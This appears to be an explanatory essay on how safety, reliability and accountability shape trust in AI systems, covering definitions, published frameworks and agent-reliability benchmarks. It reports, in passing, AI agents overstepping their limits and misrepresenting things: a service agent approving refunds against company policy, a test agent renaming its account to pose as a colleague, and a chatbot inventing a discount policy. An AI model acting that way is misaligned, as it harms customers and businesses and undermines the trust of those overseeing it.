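# Trust in AI systems: how safety, reliability and accountability depend on one another

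## What it means to trust an AI system

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake. Most psychologists, philosophers and engineers who study trust distinguish this willingness from whether the system deserves it, which depends largely on safety, reliability and accountability. Safety means keeping harm to people, property and the environment acceptably rare and limited, including when the system fails. Reliability means doing the required job consistently, over a stated time and under stated conditions. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain what happened, answer for it and put it right.

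Companies can now buy AI agents to handle everyday tasks such as refunds. These agents take actions through software tools as well as producing text. In late 2026, Amazon Web Services expanded its customer-service product with agents that predict returns and process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

Suppose a shop tries out four refund agents, each of which decides 97% of claims correctly. The first makes serious mistakes, such as paying a stranger's card or sending one customer's home address to another. The other three make only minor ones, such as asking for a photograph the customer has already sent. The second agent is down for eight hours a week, so about one customer in twenty sees an error page. The third runs all week but keeps no records, so when a customer appeals, nobody at the shop can find out which rule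 it applied. The fourth runs all week and keeps records, which a named manager reads and acts on when someone complains.

The score of 97 is the same for all four because it weights every mistake equally, covers only the claims the agent took in, and does not depend on whether anyone can check a decision later. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of agent testing in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They point out that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails equally often at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. The averaging matters more when some failures do far more damage than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

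### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Psychologists commonly define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. The vulnerability is essential, because people can cooperate without trust when nobody stands to lose anything, a point that *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) takes from an older model of trust between people. For example, a shop employee who tests an AI refund agent with a made-up order does not have to trust it, because nothing is lost if it makes a mistake.

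Trust is also specific to a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the usual form as "A trusts B to do X". A customer may trust an agent to refund a pair of shoes but not to keep her bank details private.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is whatever in the system, and in the organisation running it, would justify the willingness to depend on it. The definition includes the organisation because software cannot hire someone to read appeals or pay compensation. *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, goes further and argues that people merely rely on the AI and place their trust in its developers and users, whose behaviour can change when others hold them responsible.

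Reliance is using the system or following its output. Trust and reliance can each exist without the other. A customer who believes the refund agent would treat her fairly, but telephones a clerk anyway because the sofa cost £2,000, trusts the agent without relying on it. Everett and colleagues cite a good deal of research on people who report trusting an AI system but do not use it. Another customer might think the agent is hopeless but use it because the shop has closed its telephone line. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, calls this "reliance without trust". Everett and colleagues also describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about equally on the advice of either.

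An AI system can be trustworthy before anyone trusts it or relies on it, as the soundest of the four agents is on its first morning. People can also trust and rely on a system that does not merit it. In a Digital Today article about AI errors that build up quietly, Suja Viswesan of IBM described a customer-service agent that ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own. A customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to trust the agent less, and may trust it more.

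Engineers define trust a little differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "accepted dependence", where the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. By that definition, the customer with no telephone line does trust the refund agent. The psychologists' definition is better for asking what people think of AI products, because it does not count customers as trusting when they have no alternative.

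Some philosophers object to the idea of trusting an AI. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by arguing that only trust can be betrayed. People who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but they don't feel betrayed. If trust requires good will or a sense of obligation in the other party, then software can't be trusted any more than the clock can. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) disputes this conclusion on the ground that people attribute intent to AI systems but not to a stool. Some evidence for this comes from a study reported by Everett and colleagues, in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". The study describes how people treat AI but doesn't establish whether they are right to, so it doesn't refute the philosophers' objection. Even so, people's willingness to depend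 on a refund agent is real and measurable, whether or not the agent could betray anyone.

Under one test, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* attributes to sociology, such trust is justified if nothing went wrong. The paper itself prefers a stricter test, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Suppose a customer trusts the record-free agent because it writes politely, and she gets her money. Her trust passes the first test but fails the second, because it came from the agent's politeness. The second test is more useful here because it distinguishes trust that had good grounds from trust that was only lucky.

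### What the pillars cover

Reliability is closely related to availability, the share of time in which people can use the service when they need it. Avižienis and colleagues call reliability "continuity of correct service" and availability "readiness for correct service". An agent that cuts off every conversation for one second in each hour is available 99.97% of the time, but a ten-minute conversation to settle a claim has about a one-in-six chance of being cut off.

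Accountability is closely related to auditability, which means that people can use evidence to reconstruct and check afterwards what the system did. Avižienis and colleagues use "accountability" in a similar sense, to mean that the identity of whoever performed an operation is available and intact. In its everyday sense, accountability also requires someone to put mistakes right, since even a perfect log of a wrongful refusal does the customer little good if no one has to repay her.

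*When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot said. The chatbot told a bereaved traveller that he could claim a discount after booking, under a policy that did not exist. The airline refused to pay and argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and liable for its own conduct. The tribunal rejected this argument, which would have left nobody accountable for the chatbot's statement even though everyone knew what it had said.

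People confuse safety with reliability more often than they confuse either with accountability. A parked robotaxi with its power off will not run anybody over, but it will not take anybody home either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that stopping a software agent built on a large language model can likewise preserve safety while preventing the agent from completing its task.

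Conversely, an AI system can be reliable but unsafe. A refund agent might pay every valid claim within a minute but harm every customer by posting their address on a public page. In a column for Communications of the ACM, safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the physical example of a chemical plant that very reliably makes its product while polluting the land around it.

Leveson's other example is a gun. Someone who fires a reliable gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, is using it safely. Firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable there. Similarly, the parked robotaxi is harmless in a depot but dangerous on a level crossing. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system in its surroundings. Engineers cannot establish it by testing parts one at a time, because parts that each work perfectly can still interact in ways that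 cause an accident.

Leveson writes in a book that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes this line and accepts that neither property guarantees the other, but it also records its author's belief, after more than thirty years in reliability work, that the two are correlated. The two views are compatible, since reliability and safety can often improve together even if, as Leveson holds, one cannot substitute for the other.

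A reliable system must behave consistently, and the behaviour it repeats must be the required one. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome by running an agent on the same task several times, taking its success rate *p*, and computing (2*p* − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that wrongly refuses the same claim on every attempt therefore scores 1, which is sensible for a measure of consistency but does not make the agent reliable.

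Official lists of the characteristics of trustworthy AI differ in how they separate safety from reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability. Yet they leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise have a high average.

### From fault to failure

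Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is a departure from correct service that a user can observe.

Suppose an employee forgets to delete last year's returns policy from the documents that the refund agent consults. This is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. It becomes active when a customer asks for a refund on a coat she bought 45 days ago and the agent retrieves the old policy. The agent's working notes now contain an error, because they give the limit as 30 days instead of 60. The error becomes a failure when the agent sends the customer a refusal. Before then, a check against the current policy might catch the wrong number, and a customer who had bought her coat 20 days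 ago would have got her refund anyway.

The failure can spread to other systems. If the agent also passes its decision to the shop's accounting software, the agent's failure is a fault for that software. The fault produces an error there (a claim marked closed that should be open) and, in time, another failure, such as a wrong monthly report. Avižienis and colleagues describe this general mechanism, failure propagation, as the failure of one component entering the next as an external fault.

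Wang and colleagues open with a real case from a test in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then waited for 81 turns until the run ended. The fault was the choice to rename the account, the error was the agent's false premise that it had asked Turner, and the failure was the unfinished job. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have undone the renaming, because the account was in a system outside that memory.

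They then examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom typically came much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. These figures need care because an AI model annotated the runs, reading each only once. The sample also includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover from their mistakes. Still, the long delay is consistent with *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which reports that failures are harder to trace to their origin once they have passed through several steps.

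Wang and colleagues' most telling result came from a simple text search, without annotation. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter, a safeguard, shut down the agent that coordinated the others, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The resulting record was misleading, and people who had earlier labelled these runs usually blamed some other agent.

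### Failures that spread and distrust that spreads

Now suppose the customer with the coat also stops using the shop's parcel-tracking assistant, which runs on separate software and has never given her a wrong answer. Only her judgement of the tracking assistant has changed. This is the spread of distrust, in which a failure seen in one place lowers trust in something that has not failed.

Distrust that spreads from one product to another can look identical to failure propagation on a chart of weekly users, since use of both products drops after one of them goes wrong. But the two problems have different remedies. Deleting the old policy stops the wrong refusals but may not improve the customer's opinion of the tracking assistant, while a gracious apology might win her back even if the old policy is still in place.

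Her distrust may be reasonable. If the same team built both assistants, a careless error in one is some evidence about the other. She would be wrong only if she concluded more from the error than that connection supports. Distrust can also cause failures. A clerk who no longer trusts the agent and retypes every refund by hand will eventually mistype one.

Two failures can also happen together because they share a cause, which has to be ruled out before saying that one caused the other. If the refund agent and the system that stores its records depend on the same data centre, a power cut there takes down both, though neither failure causes the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

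### Six possible links

Among three pillars there are six directed links, and evidence for one direction is not evidence for its reverse. Each link can also be a matter of failure propagation or of the spread of distrust. System logs and incident reports bear on the first, and experiments with people on the second. For the refund agent, the questions about events in the world are these:

- Safety to reliability: if the agent pays strangers, or the shop adds safeguards to prevent it, do valid claims stop going through?
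- Safety to accountability: after a harmful mistake, does it become harder to establish what happened and who must answer for it?
- Reliability to safety: does an outage or an erratic answer expose customers to harm, for instance because a safeguard goes down with the service?
- Reliability to accountability: if the agent crashes halfway through a claim, or decides the same claim differently on two days, can anyone still reconstruct and defend the decision?
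- Accountability to safety: do harmful mistakes continue for longer when nobody records them or has to answer for them?
- Accountability to reliability: does the same fault keep interrupting the service when no one has the job of finding it, and does the record-keeping itself ever slow the service down?

The questions about judgement concern the same six relationships between safety, reliability and accountability. For example, a customer who learns that the shop keeps no records may start to doubt that its agent is safe, even if the agent has never harmed anyone.

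## How published frameworks divide trustworthiness

Engineers, standards bodies and governments have published lists of the qualities that make a system trustworthy. Safety, reliability and accountability appear on most of them, but different lists group these qualities differently and sometimes define one partly in terms of another. If a list defines reliability to include safety, the two will rise and fall together by definition, so observing this is not evidence that they depend on one another.

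### Four frameworks

The oldest of the four main frameworks comes from computer engineering. Avižienis and colleagues define "dependability" as a computer system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. They divide it into availability, reliability, safety, integrity (nobody has improperly altered the system) and maintainability (people can repair and modify it). Security overlaps with dependability because it combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. They treat accountability as a "secondary attribute" that matters mostly for security.

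In 2019, 52 experts convened by the European Union published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The research centre CSER lists them as accountability, transparency, "technical robustness and safety", human control over AI, protection of personal data, fair treatment of different groups, and the good of society and the environment. The European Commission includes reliability under technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy, reproducibility and a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. TVBEurope's *EU publishes ethical guidelines for AI* describes accountability as partly a requirement that AI systems be auditable.

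*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists fifteen characteristics at the same level, including safety, reliability, availability and accountability. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The refund agent that keeps no records would struggle to meet this definition, even if it decided claims well.

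The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) borrowed its definitions of safety and reliability from that vocabulary but arranged the qualities differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Safety stands alone, but reliability is paired with validity (fitness for the intended use), accountability with transparency, and security with resilience. The other three concern whether people can understand the system, whether it protects their privacy and whether it treats them fairly. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base because it is a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or insecure, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. NIST is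 now revising the framework.

| Framework | Safety | Reliability | Availability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Attribute of dependability | Attribute of dependability | Attribute of both dependability and security | Secondary attribute, about who performed an operation |
| EU expert group | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Part of the same requirement as safety | Not among the seven headings | Separate requirement |
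| ISO/IEC | Separate characteristic | Separate characteristic | Separate characteristic, and also part of information security | Separate characteristic, with different senses for systems and for governance |
| NIST | Separate characteristic | Paired with validity, as the base | Mentioned only under "secure and resilient" | Paired with transparency, alongside all the others |

### Where the frameworks disagree

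The frameworks disagree most about how safety relates to reliability. The EU experts put both in one requirement, NIST puts them side by side, and Rabanser and colleagues make safety a dimension of reliability. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026), a proposal about AI agents that do the work of human programmers, classes reliability as technical quality and safety as ethical alignment, along with fairness, privacy and sustainability.

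How a framework divides trustworthiness depends largely on whether it counts harm as a failure. Engineers can measure reliability as the probability *R*(*t*) that a system runs for a time *t* without any failure, and safety as the probability *S*(*t*) that it runs for the same time without a catastrophic one. Under these definitions, every catastrophic failure is also a failure, so *S*(*t*) cannot be lower than *R*(*t*), and a perfectly reliable system must be perfectly safe.

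That seems to rule out Leveson's example of a chemical plant that is reliable but pollutes. The plant counts as reliable only under a specification that covers its product and omits the land. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, and by that standard the plant fails every day. Whether it shows that a system can be reliable without being safe therefore depends on what its owners specified as its job.

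NIST lists safety as a separate characteristic, but its "valid and reliable" characteristic also covers part of safety. It includes robustness, which NIST defines partly as minimising harm to people when a system operates in an unexpected setting. If an AI agent handling refunds received a claim in a language it handles badly and passed it to a clerk instead of guessing, its caution would count towards both characteristics.

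The frameworks also differ on which qualities are essential. NIST treats reliability as necessary for trustworthiness. Avižienis and colleagues hold that systems generally need availability, integrity and maintainability, but that some do not need reliability or safety. For example, a shop could tolerate the agent that cuts out for one second every hour, as long as customers could resume where they left off.

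The gap is partly one of terminology. NIST uses "reliability" for the overall correctness of a system's operation over time, while the engineers include correctness in availability, which they define as readiness for correct service. Aleti and colleagues doubt that lacking any one quality makes a system untrustworthy in every context. Their doubt seems right for continuity of service but is harder to accept for correctness, because it is hard to think of a setting in which a shop could depend on an agent that was usually wrong.

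Frameworks often treat availability as part of security. Security specialists have long defined their subject as confidentiality, integrity and availability, because an attacker can do damage by making a service unusable as well as by stealing or altering data. NIST likewise mentions availability only as something that protection against unauthorised access helps to maintain. However, many outages involve no attacker. If the shop's agent is down for eight hours a week because of clumsy software updates, a manager going through NIST's headings could find nothing wrong with its security. The same heading also includes the word "resilient", which covers some of these outages, since a resilient system can withstand unexpected events or recover from them.

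One older definition of dependability centred on availability. Avižienis and colleagues trace it to the international telephone organisation, at a time when availability was telephone companies' main concern. This suggests that the lists in published frameworks partly reflect what worried their authors.

ISO/IEC define accountability in two ways. For a system, it means that people can trace an action uniquely to whoever or whatever performed it. In governance, it is the obligation of a person or organisation to account for its activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results. A good log can make a system accountable in the first sense, but the second applies only to people and organisations.

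### Can software be trusted, or only relied on?

If only people and organisations can answer for what happened, perhaps only they can be trustworthy. Several philosophers have argued that calling AI trustworthy is a category mistake, because it applies the concept to the wrong kind of thing, like calling a number heavy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys this debate. It describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and philosophers disagree about whether software can supply it.

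Trust is usually said to require more than reliance, either goodwill or obligation. Joshua Hatherley defends obligation, arguing that people rely on someone when they predict what she will do, and trust her when they judge that she ought to do it. Software does not know that anyone trusts it, so on either view it cannot meet the extra requirement.

A third account avoids the problem by reducing trust to a calculation that the other party will probably do what is expected. Software can meet this standard, as can simple objects such as light bulbs. Critics reply that the account describes reliance rather than trust, because it omits the possibility of betrayal, which Baier used to distinguish the two. The philosopher Mark Ryan therefore recommends replacing the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or dropping it altogether.

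Joanna Bryson argues that even if people could trust an AI system, they should not, because its makers could then escape blame by pointing to the system's supposed autonomy. Air Canada's unsuccessful attempt to blame its chatbot shows that this worry is realistic.

Defenders of trust in AI have made several replies:

- **Software has a weak form of agency.** Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI to the Berlin key, which cannot leave the lock until its owner has locked the door. The key helps to make people lock up, so in a thin sense it acts. But agency this thin may not be enough for the expectations that come with trust, since nobody would hold a key responsible for a burglary.
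- **Trust is reliance without monitoring.** Andrea Ferrario and colleagues imagine a doctor who checks a system's treatment advice at first and, after enough good results, stops checking. They call her new attitude "simple trust". Durán and Pozzi object that people can also rely on something without constantly checking it, so it is unclear what trust has added.
- **Trust is a grant of discretion.** For Philip Nickel, a doctor who lets a system settle questions she used to settle herself has handed over some of her authority. She expects the system to work as it ought to, but the obligation to make it do so falls on the designers.
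- **Trust is placed in the people behind the system.** Margit Sutrop agrees with the Justice Everywhere post that people who say they trust an AI are really trusting humans, in her view its designers and developers.

Sutrop concedes most of the original objection by accepting that people do not trust the software itself. Her reply also fits the frameworks well, because software can be safe and reliable, but only people and institutions can be accountable in the governance sense. The practical difficulty for the customer is that the shop may have bought its agent from one company, which built it on another company's model, and she may know nothing about either.

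Ryan's substitute, "reliable AI", would leave out some of what people want to know before depending on a system. Durán and Pozzi discuss computational reliabilism, a theory that counts an algorithm as reliable if it produces scientifically valuable outputs more often than not. They imagine a system whose cancer diagnoses generally match those of human specialists, but which tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. The system is still reliable by this definition, but a patient deciding whether to depend on it would also want to know how often it misses cancer and whether anyone would catch the mistake.

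The engineer Zena Assaad comes closer to what such a patient needs in *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, where she argues that trusting AI, like trusting other machines, comes down to how reliably and safely people can use it for its purpose. She also criticises policies, including the EU's AI Act and Australia's national framework, for promoting trustworthy AI without defining trust. The philosophers' dispute is hard to settle because so much of it also depends on how each side defines trust. Neither side's answer would change how often an agent fails or whether anyone is held accountable for its mistakes.

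### What accountability has to do with trust

Policy documents often assume that fairness, accountability and transparency all produce trust. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, tried to make this assumption precise. Their subtitle promises to "formalize" the relation, but the result is a classification and contains no equations. It asks five questions about any claim that something promotes trust in AI, and each has three possible answers:

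- **Who is trusting?** A user, a "subject" whom the system's decisions affect, or a "controller" such as a developer, buyer or regulator.
- **In what?** The technology, the organisation behind it, or structures such as laws and sanctions.
- **On what basis?** Understanding, social relationships or feeling.
- **With what aim?** To gain trust, maintain it or restore it.
- **Why does it matter?** Because trust that matches the facts leads to better decisions, because trust encourages adoption, or because trust is valuable in itself.

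This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but Knowles and colleagues found that the literature on trust in AI clusters around three of them. Transparency is meant to help users decide when to follow a system's output. Fairness is meant to persuade the people affected by an organisation's decisions to accept its use of AI. Accountability is meant to reduce harm by giving people laws and oversight they can trust to keep AI in check.

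On this account, transparency and accountability can promote trust in different things. A clerk who sees why the refund agent reached a decision may trust the agent more. A customer who knows that an ombudsman can order the shop to repay her may trust the ombudsman while still thinking the agent is bad at its job. The survey question "Do you trust AI?" would not capture this difference.

Knowles and colleagues then applied the five questions to 57 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Most of the transparency and fairness papers fitted the expected pattern, but the accountability papers contained surprisingly little about regulators' trust, or about trust in structures as opposed to organisations. This was the smallest group of papers, so the mismatch may not mean much. The study analyses what researchers wrote, so it cannot show whether accountability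 makes anyone more trusting, but it does show that researchers had not agreed on how it would.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review of which qualities researchers mention when they write about trustworthiness. It searched the proceedings of FAccT and of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, from 2018 onwards. Of the 241 articles that used the word "trustworthiness", it kept the 43 that did more than mention the need for trustworthiness. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness and security in 4 each, and safety and reliability in only 3 each. The review gives no count for availability.

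These numbers reflect two research communities more than AI research as a whole. Accountability and transparency are in FAccT's full name, so its papers can be expected to cover them, and engineers who study outages mostly publish elsewhere. Even so, Mehrotra and colleagues find the neglect of safety troubling, since the official frameworks treat it as a central part of trustworthiness. They ask whether it makes sense to study the trustworthiness of an AI system without examining its safety.

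They also report that 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit method for verifying that a system has the qualities in question or validating that it keeps them in real use. Many of the papers' measures came from questionnaires or from watching whether people followed an AI's advice, which can show that people trust a system but not that it is trustworthy.

### Are the three pillars separate?

Two qualities are separate in meaning if a system can have either one without the other, and independent in practice if changing one doesn't change the other. Height and weight are separate in meaning, but knowing a person's height helps in guessing their weight. Avižienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict, so the two are separate in meaning but not independent in practice.

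Overlapping definitions can make two properties seem linked when they are not. Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 claims and gets 30 wrong, including 5 in which it pays a stranger. The shop then fixes only what caused those 5 mistakes. The agent's safety improves, and its accuracy rises from 97% to 97.5%. Both scores improve because they count the same 5 claims, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that making the agent safer made it better at its ordinary work.

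A fairer test would count those 5 claims only under safety and look at the other 995. If the agent still makes 25 minor mistakes among them, the correction had no effect on the rest of its work. If it now makes 60, perhaps because a new identity check rejects customers who have changed their surname, the safety correction has made the agent less reliable, which would be a real link between the two pillars.

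Several of the published definitions overlap in this way. For Avižienis and colleagues, reliability and availability both depend on correct service, so a morning of wrong answers lowers both even if the agent never goes offline. They also define accountability through the availability and integrity of a person's identity, so accountability falls if the computer that stores those identities breaks down, even if nobody at the shop has tried to avoid a question.

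Accountability and transparency are even harder to separate. NIST states that accountability presupposes transparency, and ISO/IEC define a transparent system as one whose properties imply openness and accountability. Anyone who adopted both definitions would always find the two qualities together because of how they are defined, even without examining any systems.

Accountability in the governance sense overlaps least with safety and reliability. Whether a manager must explain a refusal and repay the customer is a separate question from how often the agent refuses wrongly or whom it harms. NIST claims that documenting risks based on evidence from past incidents helps make AI systems safer. This does not follow from its definition of safety, so evidence could support or refute it.

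## How reliability and availability are measured and lost

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose a shop tests two refund agents, and each decides 90% of claims correctly. The predictable agent fails only on claims that involve a gift card, which make up one claim in ten, and it fails on all of them. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on any claim. The shop can send gift-card claims to a clerk and leave the rest to the predictable agent, but it can't tell in advance which claims to keep from the erratic agent.

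The difference grows with repeated use. A customer who makes eight claims without a gift card will get eight correct decisions from the predictable agent. The erratic agent has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting all eight right, if its mistakes are independent.

Researchers score repeated attempts at a task in two main ways. "Pass@k" counts the task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" counts it only if all of them do. With eight attempts, the erratic agent scores almost 100% on pass@k and 43% on pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that works. A customer usually gets only one decision, so pass^k is a better guide to what a shop's customers will experience.

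### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works at an airline's customer-service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

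Each agent attempted each task five times. The team then computed twelve metrics: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of predictability and two of safety. It averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score and reports safety separately.

Outcome consistency, the most important consistency metric, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on one task. A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.8² = 0.64, and one of 0.5 gives 0. The erratic agent therefore scores 0.64 in the long run. The predictable agent is also 90% accurate, but it scores 1 because its success rate on each task is either 1 or 0.

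With only five runs per task, the metric makes agents look more consistent than they are. Five runs cannot split evenly, so an agent that succeeds half the time can never score 0 on a task, and it scores 0.2 on average. The erratic agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains that the team chose to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate what a longer series would show. The site also corrects an earlier version of the formula, which wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs now score 0.36.

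Two other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes to reach its answer, and a fourth compares the resources it uses. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. This variation matters to a shop that pays for each claim by the amount of text processed.

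Some of this variation has nothing to do with the task. The team turned off the random sampling that models normally use to choose their words, where the models supported this. The same request could still produce different results because of tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic and changes in how many other users' requests the servers were handling.

To measure robustness, the team changed the conditions and divided the agent's new accuracy by its ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. In one test, software tools had a 20% chance of failing, and in another, they returned the same information in a different format. Most agents coped well with both, although the team warns that it tried only a limited range of disruptions.

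Rewording the instructions caused more problems. The team gave agents requests with typing errors, abbreviations or a different order but the same meaning, and some models did much worse, particularly on GAIA. A customer's request may therefore fail because they typed "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and they have no way of knowing that the other wording would have worked.

Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was. A well-calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated,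 but its confidence scores don't help a shop decide which claims to pass to a clerk.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and some of the newest models are worse at it than older ones.

### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs.

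Averaged over the two benchmarks on Princeton University's site, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87.

Comparing these gains directly is a little unfair because reliability had less room to rise. A bad agent can have a high reliability score, for example by being equally poor under all conditions. A fairer comparison uses each agent's shortfall from a perfect score. Between the least and most reliable agents, the rate of wrong answers falls by a factor of about 3.3, from 83.3% to 25.4%, while the shortfall in reliability falls by a factor of about 2.4, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw gains.

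Accuracy and reliability both rose between two successive OpenAI models. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.89. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. With five runs per task, a score of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 passed some runs and failed others on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks.

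Almost two-thirds of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, which rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The team measures predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) across all tasks. Predictability can rise even if the agent gets no better at judging when it will fail. If an agent reported 90% confidence on every task and its accuracy went from 60.3% to 79.5%, its predictability would go from 0.67 to 0.83, almost exactly the improvement between the two models. GPT-5.5 is also better than GPT-5.2 at telling its successes from its failures, so some of the gain is real. But the overall score depends on accuracy more than the team intended, and it probably overstates how much reliability improved on this benchmark.

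In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong to expect unreliability to hold agents back. One is that reliability was rising slowly only compared with accuracy, and a straight line through their results would have reached 100% in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

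Very accurate agents could make the other metrics unimportant. The three accept this in principle, but they think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. None of the 15 agents is close to that on these benchmarks. However, the newest model came out in May 2026, so the results do not cover the strongest models available at the end of the year. The team also ran each benchmark with only one "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might have given different results.

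### How availability is calculated

Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their twelve metrics because it depends on the servers that run an agent, not on how the agent behaves. An agent with perfect scores on all twelve would still be useless to a customer during an outage.

Engineers calculate availability from how often a service fails and how long it takes to repair:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

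Here the time between failures includes only the time the service spends running. If a refund agent runs for 160 hours and then takes 8 hours to repair, its availability is 160/168, or 95.2%. Halving the repair time to 4 hours raises this to 97.6%, and so does doubling the running time to 320 hours. A shop that can't make failures less frequent may therefore be able to raise availability just as much by repairing them faster.

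Small differences in uptime can add up to hours of downtime. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days in 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's uptime at 99.64% and Anthropic put the Claude website's at 99.4%. That means about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website, compared with about 2 hours for a service with 99.9% availability.

Most AI products also depend on several services at once. A refund agent might need a model provider, a cloud host, the shop's order database and a payment processor, and it can't pay a refund if any of them is down. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available together about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). The agent is therefore unable to pay refunds for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours of downtime for each service.

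The shop could set up a second chain of four services as a backup, with a different company providing each one. If the two chains fail independently, both are down for 0.004² of the time, which gives an availability of about 99.998%. The agent's downtime falls from 35 hours a year to 8 minutes, assuming it switches instantly to the backup.

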